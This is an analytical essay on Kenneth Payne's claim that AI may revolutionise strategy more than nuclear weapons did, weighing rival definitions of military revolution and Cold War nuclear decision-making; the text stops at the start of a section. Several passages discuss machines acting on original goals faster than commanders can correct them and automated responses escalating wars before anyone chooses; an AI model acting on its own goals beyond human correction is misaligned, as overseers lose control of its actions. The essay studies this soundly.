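# Whether machine decision-making makes AI a strategic revolution, compared with nuclear weapons

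## The argument that AI changes who makes strategy

Kenneth Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, published in the journal *Survival*, argued that artificial intelligence (AI) may prove more revolutionary for military strategy than nuclear weapons were. Payne is a political psychologist who teaches strategic studies at King's College London. Enthusiasts in the Pentagon were then calling AI a "third offset", a technology that would make up for American weaknesses in conventional arms, as nuclear weapons had done early in the Cold War and information technology from the 1970s. Payne also compared AI with nuclear weapons, but his conclusion had little to do with offsetting American weaknesses.

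Payne's argument is new in measuring a strategic revolution by who or what makes the decisions. If the measure were destruction, AI would not qualify. One bomber destroyed Hiroshima, whereas the fire-bombing of Tokyo had taken hundreds, and no software multiplies explosive power like that. But people still decided whether to threaten an opponent with the bomb, and people on the other side decided whether to believe the threat. AI could move some of those decisions from people to machines, which on Payne's account no earlier weapon had done.

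### What the terms mean

In this argument, strategy is the use or threat of force for political ends against an opponent who is doing the same. The opponent makes strategy difficult because the strategist has to judge what other people want, how hard they will fight for it, and what they expect in return.

Deterrence means preventing an action by making its expected consequences too severe. It works only if the opponent believes the threat. Between nuclear powers, the threat depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Submarines provide this ability because they are hard for an attacker to find and destroy. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Nuclear powers have long worried that a small clash will escalate step by step into a nuclear exchange that neither side wanted.

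Command is the authority to direct military forces, and the work of understanding a situation, choosing, giving orders and supervising. No commander can do all of this in person, and delegating it creates what social scientists call the principal–agent problem. The agent who does a task may have different aims, or a different understanding, from the principal who wants it done. In *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, Payne (2015) used the example of British "mission command", in which the commander states what she wants to achieve and leaves the method to subordinates nearer the action. This relies on the subordinate's judgment and on the commander knowing what she wants, but people often find out how much they will sacrifice for a goal only once the fighting has started. A human subordinate can sometimes guess that the commander has changed her mind, but a machine that acts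 on its original goals faster than anyone can send it new ones may not.

Programmers can write a computer system's rules themselves, in the form "if A happens, do B". Emma Salisbury recalls in *Warbots*, her review for War on the Rocks, that early programs of this sort worked well in miniature worlds of toy blocks but struggled in the real one, where far more varies. In machine learning, engineers instead specify a result, and a training process adjusts the system until its outputs achieve it. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, learned partly by playing itself many times, as Payne (2016) explained in *Strategy, creativity and artificial intelligence*. Some of its moves surprised expert onlookers, who struggled to work out the reasons for them.

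A language model is a machine-learning system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, including plans and reasons. Payne's *Survival* article does not discuss language models. His examples are programs that play Go and poker, fly helicopters and win simulated dogfights, and he accordingly pictured the machine mind as a fast, tireless optimiser that did not explain its choices.

### The argument in five premises

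Payne wrote an essay and not a proof, so any numbered version is a reconstruction. This one keeps close to his text.

1. A change is a strategic revolution if it alters the essence of strategy.
2. That essence is psychological: human minds make strategy.
3. Nuclear weapons left those minds in charge.
4. AI systems will make strategic decisions.
5. They will make them in a way unlike human minds.

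Conclusion: AI is a strategic revolution, and nuclear weapons were not.

The "if" in the opening premise could mean "if" or "only if". For AI to count as a revolution, altering the essence of strategy only has to be one way to qualify, but ruling out nuclear weapons requires it to be the only way. Payne leaned towards the stricter reading when he wrote that gunpowder, steam, rifles and tanks had changed the character of war, but that their broader effect on strategy might be considered modest. He also admitted that scholars agree on little about what a revolution is. A reader who thinks, as the political scientist Robert Jervis did, that the prospect of mutual annihilation was revolutionary enough can accept everything Payne believed about machines and still reject his comparison with nuclear weapons.

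When Payne wrote of the psychological essence of strategy, he meant that "evolved, embodied and encultured human minds" have always conducted it. Evolution in small, quarrelsome groups shaped how people judge risk and read one another's intentions. Bodies bring fear, anger and fatigue into decisions. Culture supplies much of what people think is worth fighting over. He gave the example of wounded prestige, which can change a state's aims in a war and also raise the morale of the people fighting it. A machine with no stake in anyone's prestige might not respond to the same provocation. Whether that would be an improvement depends on whether the human response was a mistake or reflected what those people really cared about, and Payne did not assume either.

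He argued that nuclear weapons transformed the stakes but left frightened, fallible people to weigh them. Recordings of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 support this.

The argument's weakest premise is that AI systems will make strategic decisions. Payne described several ways for AI to affect strategy, and they differ in how much the machine decides. In one of his examples, shoals of underwater robots wait at bottlenecks in the ocean and sense the tiny distortions that a submarine causes in the earth's magnetic field. If that worked, it would matter enormously to strategy, because it would threaten the second strike of every state that relies on submarines, but the robots would only find the submarines. In another, AI serves as an "oracle" that tests leaders' pet theories against large amounts of data, and the leaders still choose. His warning about automated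 responses to fast-moving threats comes closest to the premise, since these could begin or enlarge a war before any person had chosen to. His closing sentence claims only that a non-biological intelligence may *shape* human strategy, which maps and spies also do. The argument that AI changes who makes strategy requires the stronger claim that AI will make it.

The idea that machines will decide in a way unlike human minds is similarly loose. It could mean that the machine itself is different because it has no body, evolutionary past or upbringing. That is true of any computer, even one that always chose exactly what a human general would have chosen. It could also mean that the machine's choices are different, which has to be checked by observing them. The danger that worried Payne most requires the choices to be different. He located it in the gap between how an AI solves a problem that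 people have set and how those people would solve it if they had its speed and precision. He expected such a gap because people settle for "good enough", fudge conflicts between their goals and revise them halfway through, while a system built to maximise a score does none of this unless someone has managed to include it in the score.

He saw the gap as an unusually severe principal–agent problem. Should the machine act on what its principals wanted when they switched it on, what they want now, or what it calculates they will turn out to have wanted? These can lead it to pick different targets. Societies have had a very long time to develop ways of managing human agents, but almost no time to develop ways of managing machine agents.

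### How firmly Payne claimed it

The numbered conclusion is blunter than anything in the article. Payne wrote that AI "may warrant the tag 'revolutionary'" insofar as it departs from human psychology, and he called nuclear weapons "perhaps not truly revolutionary". He also said at the start that he wanted to avoid the hyperbole surrounding the subject.

He was writing about the future. In 2018 guidance systems already steered weapons within limits people had set in advance, and intelligence agencies already used software to find patterns in large datasets. There were few other examples. Unmanned aircraft couldn't fly the complex missions that crewed ones did, and robots stumbled on rough ground. AI in general was, in his description, narrow and brittle, meaning that a system did its one task well but failed at others. He thought a profound shift was coming but did not say when.

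Payne's publisher made a stronger claim than his article did. Georgetown University Press, describing his book from the same year, *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, said that AI would revolutionise strategy more than anything in the last three thousand years of military history. Critics of the idea often have something like this version in mind, and refuting it leaves the article's more cautious claim largely intact. But a claim that something may happen, to some extent, at an unstated date is very hard to get wrong, and it gives a defence ministry little to plan around. The argument becomes interesting only when someone specifies which decisions will pass to machines, and roughly when. Payne's own answer to that question has changed.

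### From tactical machines to language models

The idea began as a more modest claim about delegating battlefield decisions to machines. In 2016, Payne and Kareem Ayoub, a researcher in medicine and AI at Oxford, published "Strategy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. In a preview of the article, Payne predicted that machines would act too quickly for senior commanders to control, and that pausing to consult a human would be a poor strategy against an enemy whose machines did not pause. These predictions concerned tactics, the conduct of particular fights. Asked whether AI would ever make a good strategist, Payne answered "yes, but not yet, or any time soon". He did not consider AlphaGo's famous moves creative, because he thought the program was calculating within a game whose rules never change and had no grasp of what its moves meant.

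Payne's *Strategy, Evolution, and War* (2018) places the argument in a long history with two revolutions: the development of human social intelligence about 100,000 years ago, which made strategy possible, and the arrival of machine intelligence now. Yet according to Aaron Cross, who reviewed the book for Air University Press, Payne ranked writing as the most strategically revolutionary development in the history he surveyed, because it let people keep and share their reasoning outside their own heads. The historian Ryan Shaffer (2019) reports in his review that writing didn't break the human monopoly on strategy because it only handles information, while AI also makes decisions. The distinction is fair, but it makes the argument depend even more on the claim that machines really will decide.

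According to Cross's summary, the book describes the AI that armies could already use for tactical tasks in 2018 as following a recognisably human strategic logic, only faster. It attributes an alien way of thinking to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to handle any kind of problem and not just the one it was built for. Such a system would have no inherited instinct to survive and no need to get along with others, and it would look for the best solution where a person would accept an adequate one. This further complicates the argument, because the five premises require a single system that both makes decisions and thinks in an alien way, and on the book's account no such system existed in 2018.

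By 2021, when *I, Warbot* appeared, Payne was forecasting that such machines would make "incredible combatants, but limited strategists" (quoted in Hoffman, 2023, *Four Battlegrounds and I, Warbot*). The book borrows the philosopher Margaret Boden's division of creativity into exploring a given space of possibilities, combining existing ideas, and transforming the space itself. In Salisbury's account, Payne argues that machines excel at exploring, only appear to combine, and cannot transform. He holds that strategy requires transformation because wars keep producing situations that no one has written into the rules.

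Payne was more explicit in a 2021 interview with the Carnegie Council, a think tank on ethics in international affairs. He expected humans to keep a place at the strategic level of war for the rest of his lifetime. Machines would take over tactical choices, and might well take over the operational level, where a commander combines separate battles into a campaign and decides when to send in reserves. He thought there would have to be a firebreak somewhere above that level, but admitted that nobody knew where. He also distinguished the nature of war from its character. War's nature is violence between human groups, with its politics, passion and chance, and is supposed to stay constant, while its character varies with weapons and societies. He said the nature of war would mostly survive AI, except for decision-making, the one respect in which he was still prepared to call AI revolutionary.

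Language models led Payne to revise his argument. The 2021 abstract of his *Minds Make Strategy* had stated that AI makes no attempt to understand the minds of other actors. In *Will machines make strategy?*, a later essay for Engelsberg Ideas, he described asking a language model whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Its training data stopped in the summer of 2021, months before the invasion. Nine times out of ten, the model rated an invasion "likely", which Payne took to mean a probability of 60 to 79 per cent. It cited President Putin's secrecy and sensitivity to slights, and it disputed parts of a published psychological portrait of him. This evidence is anecdotal, since it concerns a single event and Payne knew the outcome when he asked. He nevertheless concluded from it that humans are no longer the only strategic intelligence, though he hoped that no one was seriously proposing to hand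 geopolitical decisions to machines.

His explanation was that language contains people's models of one another, so a system trained on enough of it picks up some human psychology. If he is right, the two premises about AI have started to conflict. A machine that can reason about an adversary's intentions is a much more plausible maker of strategic decisions than a Go program, but it is also less alien. Payne called the result "eerily familiar and oddly alien". Experiments can begin to measure how familiar and how alien these systems are, and Payne (2026) has since tried to do this in *AI Arms and Influence* by having language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers.

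Others have compared AI with nuclear weapons out of a different worry. In *The Metamorphosis*, published in The Atlantic in 2019, Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a computer scientist and dean at MIT, wrote that AI might eventually transform human reasoning and decision-making in general, and unsettle everything from nuclear détente to friendship. Nye (2021) summarised the warning in their 2021 book, *The Age of AI*, as a challenge to the primacy of human reason. That is a far broader claim than Payne's, since it covers science and ordinary life as well as war. According to Gizmodo's account of the book, the three argue that deterrence and disarmament both depend on being able to work out what the other side is thinking, and that AI takes this ability away. This could happen even if people still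 made every strategic decision, as long as neither side could tell what the other's systems were capable of, whereas Payne's argument depends on whether people or machines make those decisions.

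## What counts as a revolution in strategy

Payne ranked AI above nuclear weapons because he judged both by whether they displace human minds from strategy. Other writers have judged military revolutions by fighting power, by their effect on whole societies, or by whether war remains the same kind of activity. Nuclear weapons rank much higher on some of these criteria than on Payne's.

### Fighting power, society and the nature of war

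In *Cavalry to Computer*, a 1994 article in *The National Interest*, the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich argued that a military revolution requires all four of these elements: technological change, military systems that use the technology, new operational concepts (ways of fighting with those systems), and organisational adaptation. Together they must fundamentally alter "the character and conduct of conflict" by dramatically increasing the effectiveness of armed forces, often tenfold or more.

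New concepts and new organisations usually separate the winners from the losers. In 1940 British and French armoured forces roughly equalled the Germans' in size and quality, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios. But the Germans had worked out how to use armour, aircraft and radios together and had built formations to do it, and France fell in six weeks. Krepinevich also did not consider the 1991 Gulf War a revolution, because the American forces had not dramatically changed their doctrine or organisation. They had dropped roughly as many laser-guided bombs as in their 1972 air operations in Southeast Asia. His definition is demanding enough to exclude such a one-sided victory, but it has no requirement about who makes the decisions.

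Knox and Murray (2001), in *The Dynamics of Military Revolution, 1300-2050*, distinguished revolutions in military affairs (RMAs) from military revolutions. An RMA is a cluster of changes in technology, tactics, doctrine or organisation that stays within the military sphere. Military institutions direct it, though usually with difficulty. A military revolution is much larger. Vast social and political changes drive it, nobody controls or foresees it, and such revolutions "recast society and the state as well as military organizations". Modern War Institute's *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare* lists the five that Knox and Murray identified in the West since about 1618: the creation of the modern state and its military institutions, the French Revolution, the Industrial Revolution, the First World War (which combined the previous three), and nuclear weapons with ballistic missiles.

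Nuclear weapons therefore qualified in 2001. Twenty years later, Murray gave another list of five in *Thoughts on RMAs and the Rise of the West*. The last revolution on it is a combination of science, information technology and communications that began towards the end of the Second World War, and nuclear weapons no longer have their own entry. Applying the definition evidently takes a good deal of judgment, even for Murray, who helped write it.

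The strategist Colin Gray used the distinction between the nature of war and its character, which goes back to the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. In a 1999 book Gray wrote that "nothing essential changes in the nature and function (or purpose)" of strategy and war, whereas their character does change. If a revolution had to change the nature of war, no weapon in history would count as one by Gray's account, though his statement isn't a definition of revolution.

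In the 2017 article *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?*, F. G. Hoffman, a former Marine officer at the National Defense University in Washington, asked whether AI, unlike earlier military revolutions, might change the nature of war. He added two revolutions to Knox and Murray's five: the information age and a coming "autonomous revolution" of robots and learning machines. By 2019, in *Healthy Skepticism about the Future of Disruptive Technology and Modern War*, written for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he thought the new era was beginning.

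In a 2017 article, Hoffman considered how machines could affect the three tendencies that Clausewitz found in every war. The first is passion. Automated propaganda could inflame a population, while robot armies could leave it indifferent to a war in which few of its own people die. The second is chance. Machines remove errors caused by fear and fatigue but add new ones when they break down or learn something nobody intended. The third is political direction, which weakens if attacks come so fast that leaders must delegate the response in advance. Hoffman concluded that war's nature changes in degree, because the balance among these tendencies shifts, but that war is still essentially politically directed violence.

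Hoffman concluded that war remains an instrument of policy "as long as humans are responsible for directing war" and for building and maintaining the machines. Payne's argument concerns what happens if humans stop directing it. Hoffman asked whether very fast decisions might take civilians and policy out of a conflict, and whether that would change war's nature or only its conduct. But he expected people to go on directing the fight, so his conclusion can't be used against someone who expects them to stop.

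### Payne's two revolutions

Payne identified two great revolutions, the emergence of human social intelligence and the arrival of machine intelligence. All of recorded military history falls between them. He considered the futurist Alvin Toffler's list of three revolutions, in agriculture, industry and information, but preferred his own.

Payne left out gunpowder, steam, rifles and tanks because they had not affected "higher-level principles", such as the value of surprise and of concentrating force in space and time. A commander with tanks wants to arrive unexpectedly and in strength, just as a commander with cavalry did. This test is different from the psychological one, and AI seems to fail it, since Payne himself expected military AI to improve deception and the rapid concentration of force, which would apply the same principles faster. If tanks are left out because those principles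 survived, AI ought to be left out too, unless it is judged by the psychological test.

Payne gave one example of how replacing human minds with machines would change a principle of strategy. Clausewitz thought defence was inherently strong, and Payne traced part of this strength to human psychology: people value what they hold more than what they might gain, and they gamble more when they are losing. A machine without these tendencies would not favour the defender in the same way. This is a good example of what the psychological definition can contribute, but the prediction might be wrong, because a language model trained on human writing could have picked up the same attachment to what it holds.

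The table applies the four approaches to four technologies. Krepinevich and Gray were writing in the 1990s, so their entries for AI are extrapolations.

| | Krepinevich: much greater fighting power, through all four elements | Knox and Murray: society and state recast | Gray: nature of war changed | Payne: human minds displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | Yes, more than once | No; an RMA during the rise of the modern state | No | No |
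| Railway and telegraph | Yes, together with rifled weapons | Only as part of the Industrial Revolution | No | No |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes in 2001; no separate entry in Murray's 2021 list | No | "Perhaps not" |
| AI | Possibly, if forces reorganise around it | Possibly; Hoffman expects it | No; Hoffman says only in degree | Possibly, if machines decide and do so differently |

These writers mostly agree on what the technologies did. Krepinevich and Murray, for instance, give similar accounts of gunpowder. Cannon appeared on European battlefields in significant numbers in the early fourteenth century but took almost a hundred years to transform siege warfare. From the 1420s, French artillery could quickly break castles that had once held out for months. Krepinevich calls this a military revolution and counts naval guns and muskets as further ones. Murray calls gunpowder the first revolution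 in military affairs (RMA), because each generation could improve its guns, whereas few societies could copy the English longbow, which required archers to train from childhood. The two differ only over how large a change must be to count as a military revolution rather than an RMA.

### A bigger bomb and a different commander

Payne and Krepinevich disagree about the kind of change that counts as a revolution, not only its size. Two hypothetical cases can separate kind from size. In case A, a country's leaders receive a bomb a thousand times stronger than any they had before, and the same people still decide whether to use it. In case B, the arsenal stays the same, but a learned system now decides when to threaten, when to fire and when to stop.

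By Krepinevich's definition, neither case is a revolution yet. Case A has a new technology and a more powerful weapon, but no new way of fighting or new organisation. It could become a revolution once the armed forces rebuilt themselves around the bomb. He estimates that the actual nuclear transition, with its missiles, doctrines and new commands, took about fifteen years. Case B reorganises command, but to qualify it would also have to make the arsenal dramatically more effective. If the system fought exactly as well as the generals it replaced, the change would not meet his definition, even though generals no longer made the decisions.

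Knox and Murray's definition favours case A, if the bomb is frightening enough to make the state and society reorganise. Case B might happen in secret, with no effect on civilian life. A defence ministry would have chosen it, so it would look more like an RMA. According to *Why RMAs Still Matter*, a Strategy Bridge commentary on Knox and Murray's book, RMAs have little or no influence above the tactical and operational levels. That can't be true of a machine that decides whether to start a war. Knox and Murray's categories suit the history of states much better than this question.

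For Gray, case A changes only war's character. So does case B, as long as the system still serves a government's political purpose. If it fought without serving anyone's policy, the violence would no longer be political, and even a strict follower of Clausewitz might have to admit that war's nature had changed.

By Payne's definition, case A is not a revolution and case B is, at least if the system thinks differently from a human. If such a system made exactly the choices the leaders would have made, his wording would still allow us to call it a revolution, even though every war would go as before.

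A change in size is also harder to separate from a change in kind in history than in the thought experiment. The largest hydrogen bombs of the 1950s were about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and Jervis thought that destruction on this scale had changed the logic of war, because even the losing side could now annihilate the winner. Krepinevich compared military revolutions to water that cools gradually but turns to ice at 32 degrees Fahrenheit. A critic of Payne can similarly argue that in case A, enough extra destruction may change what force is good for, even if the same people stay in charge.

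### Whether Payne's definition settles the result

An obvious objection is that Payne's definition decides the answer in advance. If the essence of strategy is that human minds conduct it, no weapon under human control can revolutionise strategy, whatever it does to the world. A bomb able to kill everyone on earth would fail the test, while a crude tripwire that launched missiles whenever a sensor detected a flash could pass, because it has no body, culture or evolved fears. Payne introduced his scheme of two revolutions by saying that it "may be more apt for considering AI", which suggests that he may have chosen the criterion to suit the case.

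The best reply is that every definition reflects what its author thinks fundamental. Krepinevich wanted to warn American planners that their military lead might not last, so he looked for changes that win wars. Knox and Murray were interested in what shapes states and armies. Davis (2019), writing about deterrence in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, called an action strategic if it could shift the balance of power. By that measure, software that found an enemy's mobile missiles could have strategic effects whether a person or a machine gave the order to fire. Each of these definitions favours some candidates over others, so Payne can reasonably use one that does too.

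A definition is useful if it draws attention to something that explains events and that other definitions miss. Payne's definition draws attention to a danger that Krepinevich's gives no reason to look for. Payne points out that people's limited aims help keep real wars limited. A machine acting on fixed goals might not stop where the people it acts for would have stopped.

But the reply works better for AI than for nuclear weapons. Payne's definition leaves open whether AI is a revolution, since his premises about machines could be false. It excludes nuclear weapons simply because presidents still make the decisions, however much the bomb changed what they dared to do. Payne's article doesn't give the separate argument he needs for why only a change in the decision-maker should count. Without one, it is more reasonable to treat the displacement of human minds as one of several ways to revolutionise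 strategy, and to drop the ranking.

### The comparison with electricity

In *Engines of Power* (2021), the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argued that AI is more like electricity than like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers, though much of the writing on military AI treats it as a similarly narrow invention. They class AI and electricity as general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, spread into many different uses, and bring their full benefits only when other technologies and organisations change around them. Factories, for example, saved little energy by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory.

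They expect the military effects of such technologies to be broad, to come partly through civilian industry, and to arrive late. Electricity fits this pattern well. Around 1900 many people expected it to produce a war-winning weapon, such as a ray that would destroy whole armies. Instead it gave armed forces searchlights, radio and centrally aimed naval guns, and it helped factories to mass-produce weapons. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, but in 1904 even Bradley Fiske, a leader in electrifying the US Navy, wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". The German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938.

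Nuclear fission had only a few military uses by comparison, and a state can maintain a nuclear arsenal without a strong civilian nuclear industry. This difference affects which states benefit. Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia before and during the First World War. Russia nearly kept up in submarines, which need a fairly narrow set of skills, but fell far behind in military radio because it had too few electrical firms and engineers. At Tannenberg in 1914, where the Germans took 100,000 Russian prisoners, they had access to detailed Russian communications and marching orders. If AI is like electricity, the advantage will go to countries with many competent AI engineers, and a poor state will not be able to make itself safe with a few good systems. Nuclear weapons can give a poor state some of that safety. Payne noted that even North Korea's rough arsenal can deter stronger states.

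The comparison also suggests that AI will have no equivalent of Hiroshima, a single day after which everyone can see that war has changed. Ding and Dafoe cite Payne among those who expect large effects too soon because they mistake rapid progress in a technology for rapid adoption by armed forces. If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, it could take until around the 2050s to have those effects. The date is only a rough guide because it comes from one historical case, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge both the limits of a single case and some evidence that adoption is speeding up. Still, the rapid improvement of AI models since 2021 doesn't refute them, because their claim is about how long armies take to reorganise. Much military AI still speeds up familiar work, but that doesn't refute Payne either, since early electrical equipment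 often did the same.

Payne agrees with Ding and Dafoe that AI's effects will be broad. He wrote that it would affect logistics, weapon design and personnel management, and that it would change society more profoundly than nuclear weapons did. On Knox and Murray's definition, this alone might make AI a military revolution, even if no machine ever acted as a strategist. Ding and Dafoe concede that autonomy distinguishes some AI systems from electricity. The history of electricity is good evidence of how slowly armed forces absorb a new technology, but very poor evidence of what happens when the technology makes choices.

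Radio shows that a technology can change who decides without making decisions itself. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Captains at sea had largely been their own masters, and radio let officials on land challenge them. People still made every decision, but radio changed which people made some of them. Payne's test, which separates human minds from machines, would not detect this change. The same could be true of nuclear weapons, which left decisions to humans but may have changed which humans made them and how much time they had.

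## Whether nuclear weapons left human decision-making unchanged

Payne's ranking depends on his premise that nuclear weapons left decisions to human minds. The first people to write about the bomb cared less about who would decide to use it than about whether either side could win a war once both had it.

### The case for a nuclear revolution

Soon after Hiroshima, the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946) that the bomb's main novelty was the speed of destruction rather than greater violence. Ordinary explosives and incendiaries could destroy a city just as thoroughly, but they took longer. People who had thought it horrible that wars lasted four or five years now faced wars that might last a few days.

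J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientists who built the bomb, called it a weapon for aggressors. Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor had no reason to fear retaliation. A state gains little by destroying its enemy's cities a few hours before it loses its own. Retaliation need not be certain to deter an aggressor, as long as the aggressor believes there is a good chance of it. Brodie concluded that the chief purpose of armed forces had changed from winning wars to averting them. In his view, the United States first had to make sure it could strike back after an attack.

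Albert Wohlstetter argued in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence had stringent requirements. By the late 1950s many people assumed that once both sides had nuclear weapons, each could automatically retaliate after a first strike. But bombers that an enemy can destroy on their runways will not deter an attack. Missile submarines and hardened silos later gave both superpowers forces that were much harder to destroy, and Robert Jervis's argument starts from that condition.

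If each side has a secure second strike, meaning it can retaliate after the worst attack the other can make, neither can protect its cities, whether it strikes first or waits. Strategists distinguish denial, which prevents an enemy from getting what he wants, as a fortress does, from punishment, which makes him regret trying. Two countries with secure second strikes rely mainly on punishment.

In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Jervis used two tests of whether a country has won a war. The stricter test is whether the country ended the war better off than it began. The looser one is whether fighting left it better off than the concessions that would have avoided the war. Britain and France failed the stricter test in the Second World War but passed the looser one, because a Nazi victory would have been worse. Jervis thought no country could pass either test in an all-out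 nuclear war.

Jervis also thought the speed of nuclear destruction mattered. A government losing a conventional war can ask for terms before the damage becomes intolerable, but nuclear devastation could follow a limited clash within hours. Leaders therefore had good reason to avoid serious crises as well as wars. He expected peace between the superpowers if their leaders were "sensible", but allowed that war could still come by accident, or because a government thought not fighting would be worse.

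When Jervis wrote, the superpowers had gone more than 25 years without a severe crisis, unless one counted 1973. The political scientist John Mueller gave the bomb little credit for this. He thought modern societies and conventional weapons would have kept the peace anyway, because a jump from a fifth-floor window deters people about as well as one from the fiftieth. Jervis answered that most people in the defeated Axis countries had survived the war and many had later prospered, which nobody could expect after a nuclear war. But he agreed with Mueller that the Soviet Union was largely satisfied with what it had. If neither side much wanted to attack, the long peace is weaker evidence for the bomb's influence.

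In *The meaning of the nuclear revolution*, Jervis (1989) argued that the possibility of nuclear war had changed the psychology of statesmanship. This directly contradicts Payne. On Jervis's account, humans still made strategy after 1945, but not in the same way as before.

### Payne's answer

Payne replied that nuclear weapons had changed the balance between denial and punishment but had not introduced either. Nuclear powers still practised denial when they hardened and hid their missiles to blunt an attack. According to the Hoover Institution's account of Brodie's book, a bomb of roughly the Hiroshima type may do little damage to a hardened target. Payne's example of punishment before 1945 is pre-emptive war, an odd choice because a pre-emptive attack usually aims to disable the enemy's forces. The bombing of cities in the Second World War would have been a better example.

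He also saw a "macabre logic" in the work of Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist. Kahn argued that a country able to threaten the next step of escalation might force its opponent to give in, even after an exchange of hydrogen bombs. Some officials thought similarly. A secret 1972 White House memorandum, which Jervis quotes, defined sufficient nuclear forces as those that would leave the United States noticeably better off than the Soviet Union after a war. Jervis objected that this ignores whether the "winner" would regret having fought at all. He is right about the logic, but the memorandum supports Payne's view of the people, because it shows officials still judging a war by who came out ahead more than 25 years after Hiroshima.

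Payne's better evidence comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis. In the 1950s and 1960s some theorists used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out how a government could threaten or use nuclear force in a calculated way. Payne credits the period's systematic thinking with improving arms control and removing some acute vulnerabilities. But when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev misjudged how Washington would react to missiles in Cuba, the Americans were, in Payne's words, "feeling their way forward amid great confusion and fear", rather than behaving like players in a mathematical game.

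Jervis used the same crisis to support his own case. He quotes an account in which Kennedy worried less about Khrushchev's intentions than about human error lower in the chain of command. When Kennedy heard that an American U-2 spy plane had strayed over Russia, he remarked, "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word." Kennedy had reason to worry. Johnson notes in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* that the United States also test-launched an intercontinental missile from California at the height of the crisis.

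Like leaders in earlier crises, Kennedy was frightened, but he feared losing control of events that could destroy both countries within days. According to Jervis, he was unwilling to push the Soviet side as hard as he could, and the outcome was more a compromise than an American victory. The Cuban missile crisis therefore supports both Payne's claim that human psychology still governed strategy and Jervis's claim that the bomb had changed what that psychology led people to do.

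Soviet leaders felt fear too. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) recounts a 1972 command exercise at which Leonid Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industry. When he was asked to press a button, he trembled and wanted his defence minister to confirm that it was only an exercise. The story depends on one general's memory, but it illustrates what Payne means by an embodied mind.

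The nuclear taboo, the strong norm against using these weapons that grew up after 1945, may be the best evidence that culture still shaped strategy. Payne points out that a nuclear weapon can be small, that an army could use one in an almost empty area, and that there is no obvious ethical difference between a nuclear strike and a conventional raid with the same explosive power. Yet any use would now be a momentous historical decision, which the size of the explosion does not explain. But the taboo is also a restraint on leaders that did not exist before the bomb, which counts against the claim that nuclear weapons left their decisions unchanged. It also exists alongside deterrence, which depends on a credible threat to kill enormous numbers of civilians.

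### What carried on after 1945

Much of military life continued as before. Payne attributes this to tradition and inertia, which survive because crises are rare and unlike one another, so armed forces face little pressure to become efficient. They kept more amphibious and airborne troops than their usefulness justified, and pilots still preferred crewed aircraft. Senior officers were generally conservative about nuclear weapons, and civilians did more of the radical thinking. Each superpower also adapted the bomb to its own circumstances. In the United States, the bomber force, Strategic Air Command, became dominant before missile submarines gave the navy a larger role. The Soviet Union put most of its effort into land-based missiles, which suited its huge territory, and showed no discernible interest in American game theory.

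Leaders kept taking risks to intimidate each other and worrying about whether their threats were credible. The superpowers fought through allies and clients in other countries and tried, with some success, to avoid direct clashes. Payne concedes one large change, that the prospect of nuclear war limited provocations above some hazy level.

The interviews in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) show that old and new ideas about war coexisted in the same headquarters. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, a former chief of the Soviet General Staff, said that by the early 1970s even conservative generals thought nuclear weapons had no real military use. But General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for him, described plans for a conventional counter-offensive that would advance 500 kilometres in its first five to seven days and lose half the Soviet tanks. Planners could consider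 an offensive on that scale because they had the SS-20, an accurate nuclear missile that NATO would have found hard to destroy. Having nuclear weapons did not stop them from planning to win a conventional war, and in this case it encouraged them to do so.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the broadest argument of this kind in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). States with secure arsenals kept competing over arms, allies and strategically valuable territory, though they should have cared much less about these if Jervis was right. Lieber and Press argue that they kept competing because a secure second strike is hard to obtain and keep, since a rival can always build more accurate missiles and better sensors to find and destroy the arsenal.

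One of the Soviet interviews supports their explanation. Viktor Surikov, a senior missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that well-informed Soviet leaders did not believe their missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond effectively, and therefore planned to strike first in a crisis. Akhromeev, however, said that pre-emption had long been technically impossible and that the leadership would in any case take too long to decide. The interviews don't settle which of them was right. But if Surikov was even partly right, Soviet leaders lacked confidence in the second-strike capability that Jervis's argument treats as secure.

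This evidence weakens Jervis's case more than it strengthens Payne's. A state that builds more missiles because its existing ones are vulnerable is making a fairly cold calculation, and a machine might make the same one. Keeping paratroopers is also weak evidence of who would order a nuclear strike. Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* on a related book, *The Revolution that Failed*, gives one reason these arguments last so long: war is the ultimate test of military effectiveness, but wars are rare and each is different. No two nuclear powers have fought an all-out war, so nobody has tested the theories that matter most here.

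### Less time, fewer options and different people

A more serious objection to Payne is that nuclear weapons changed how decisions were made and who could make them, even though the decision-makers were still human.

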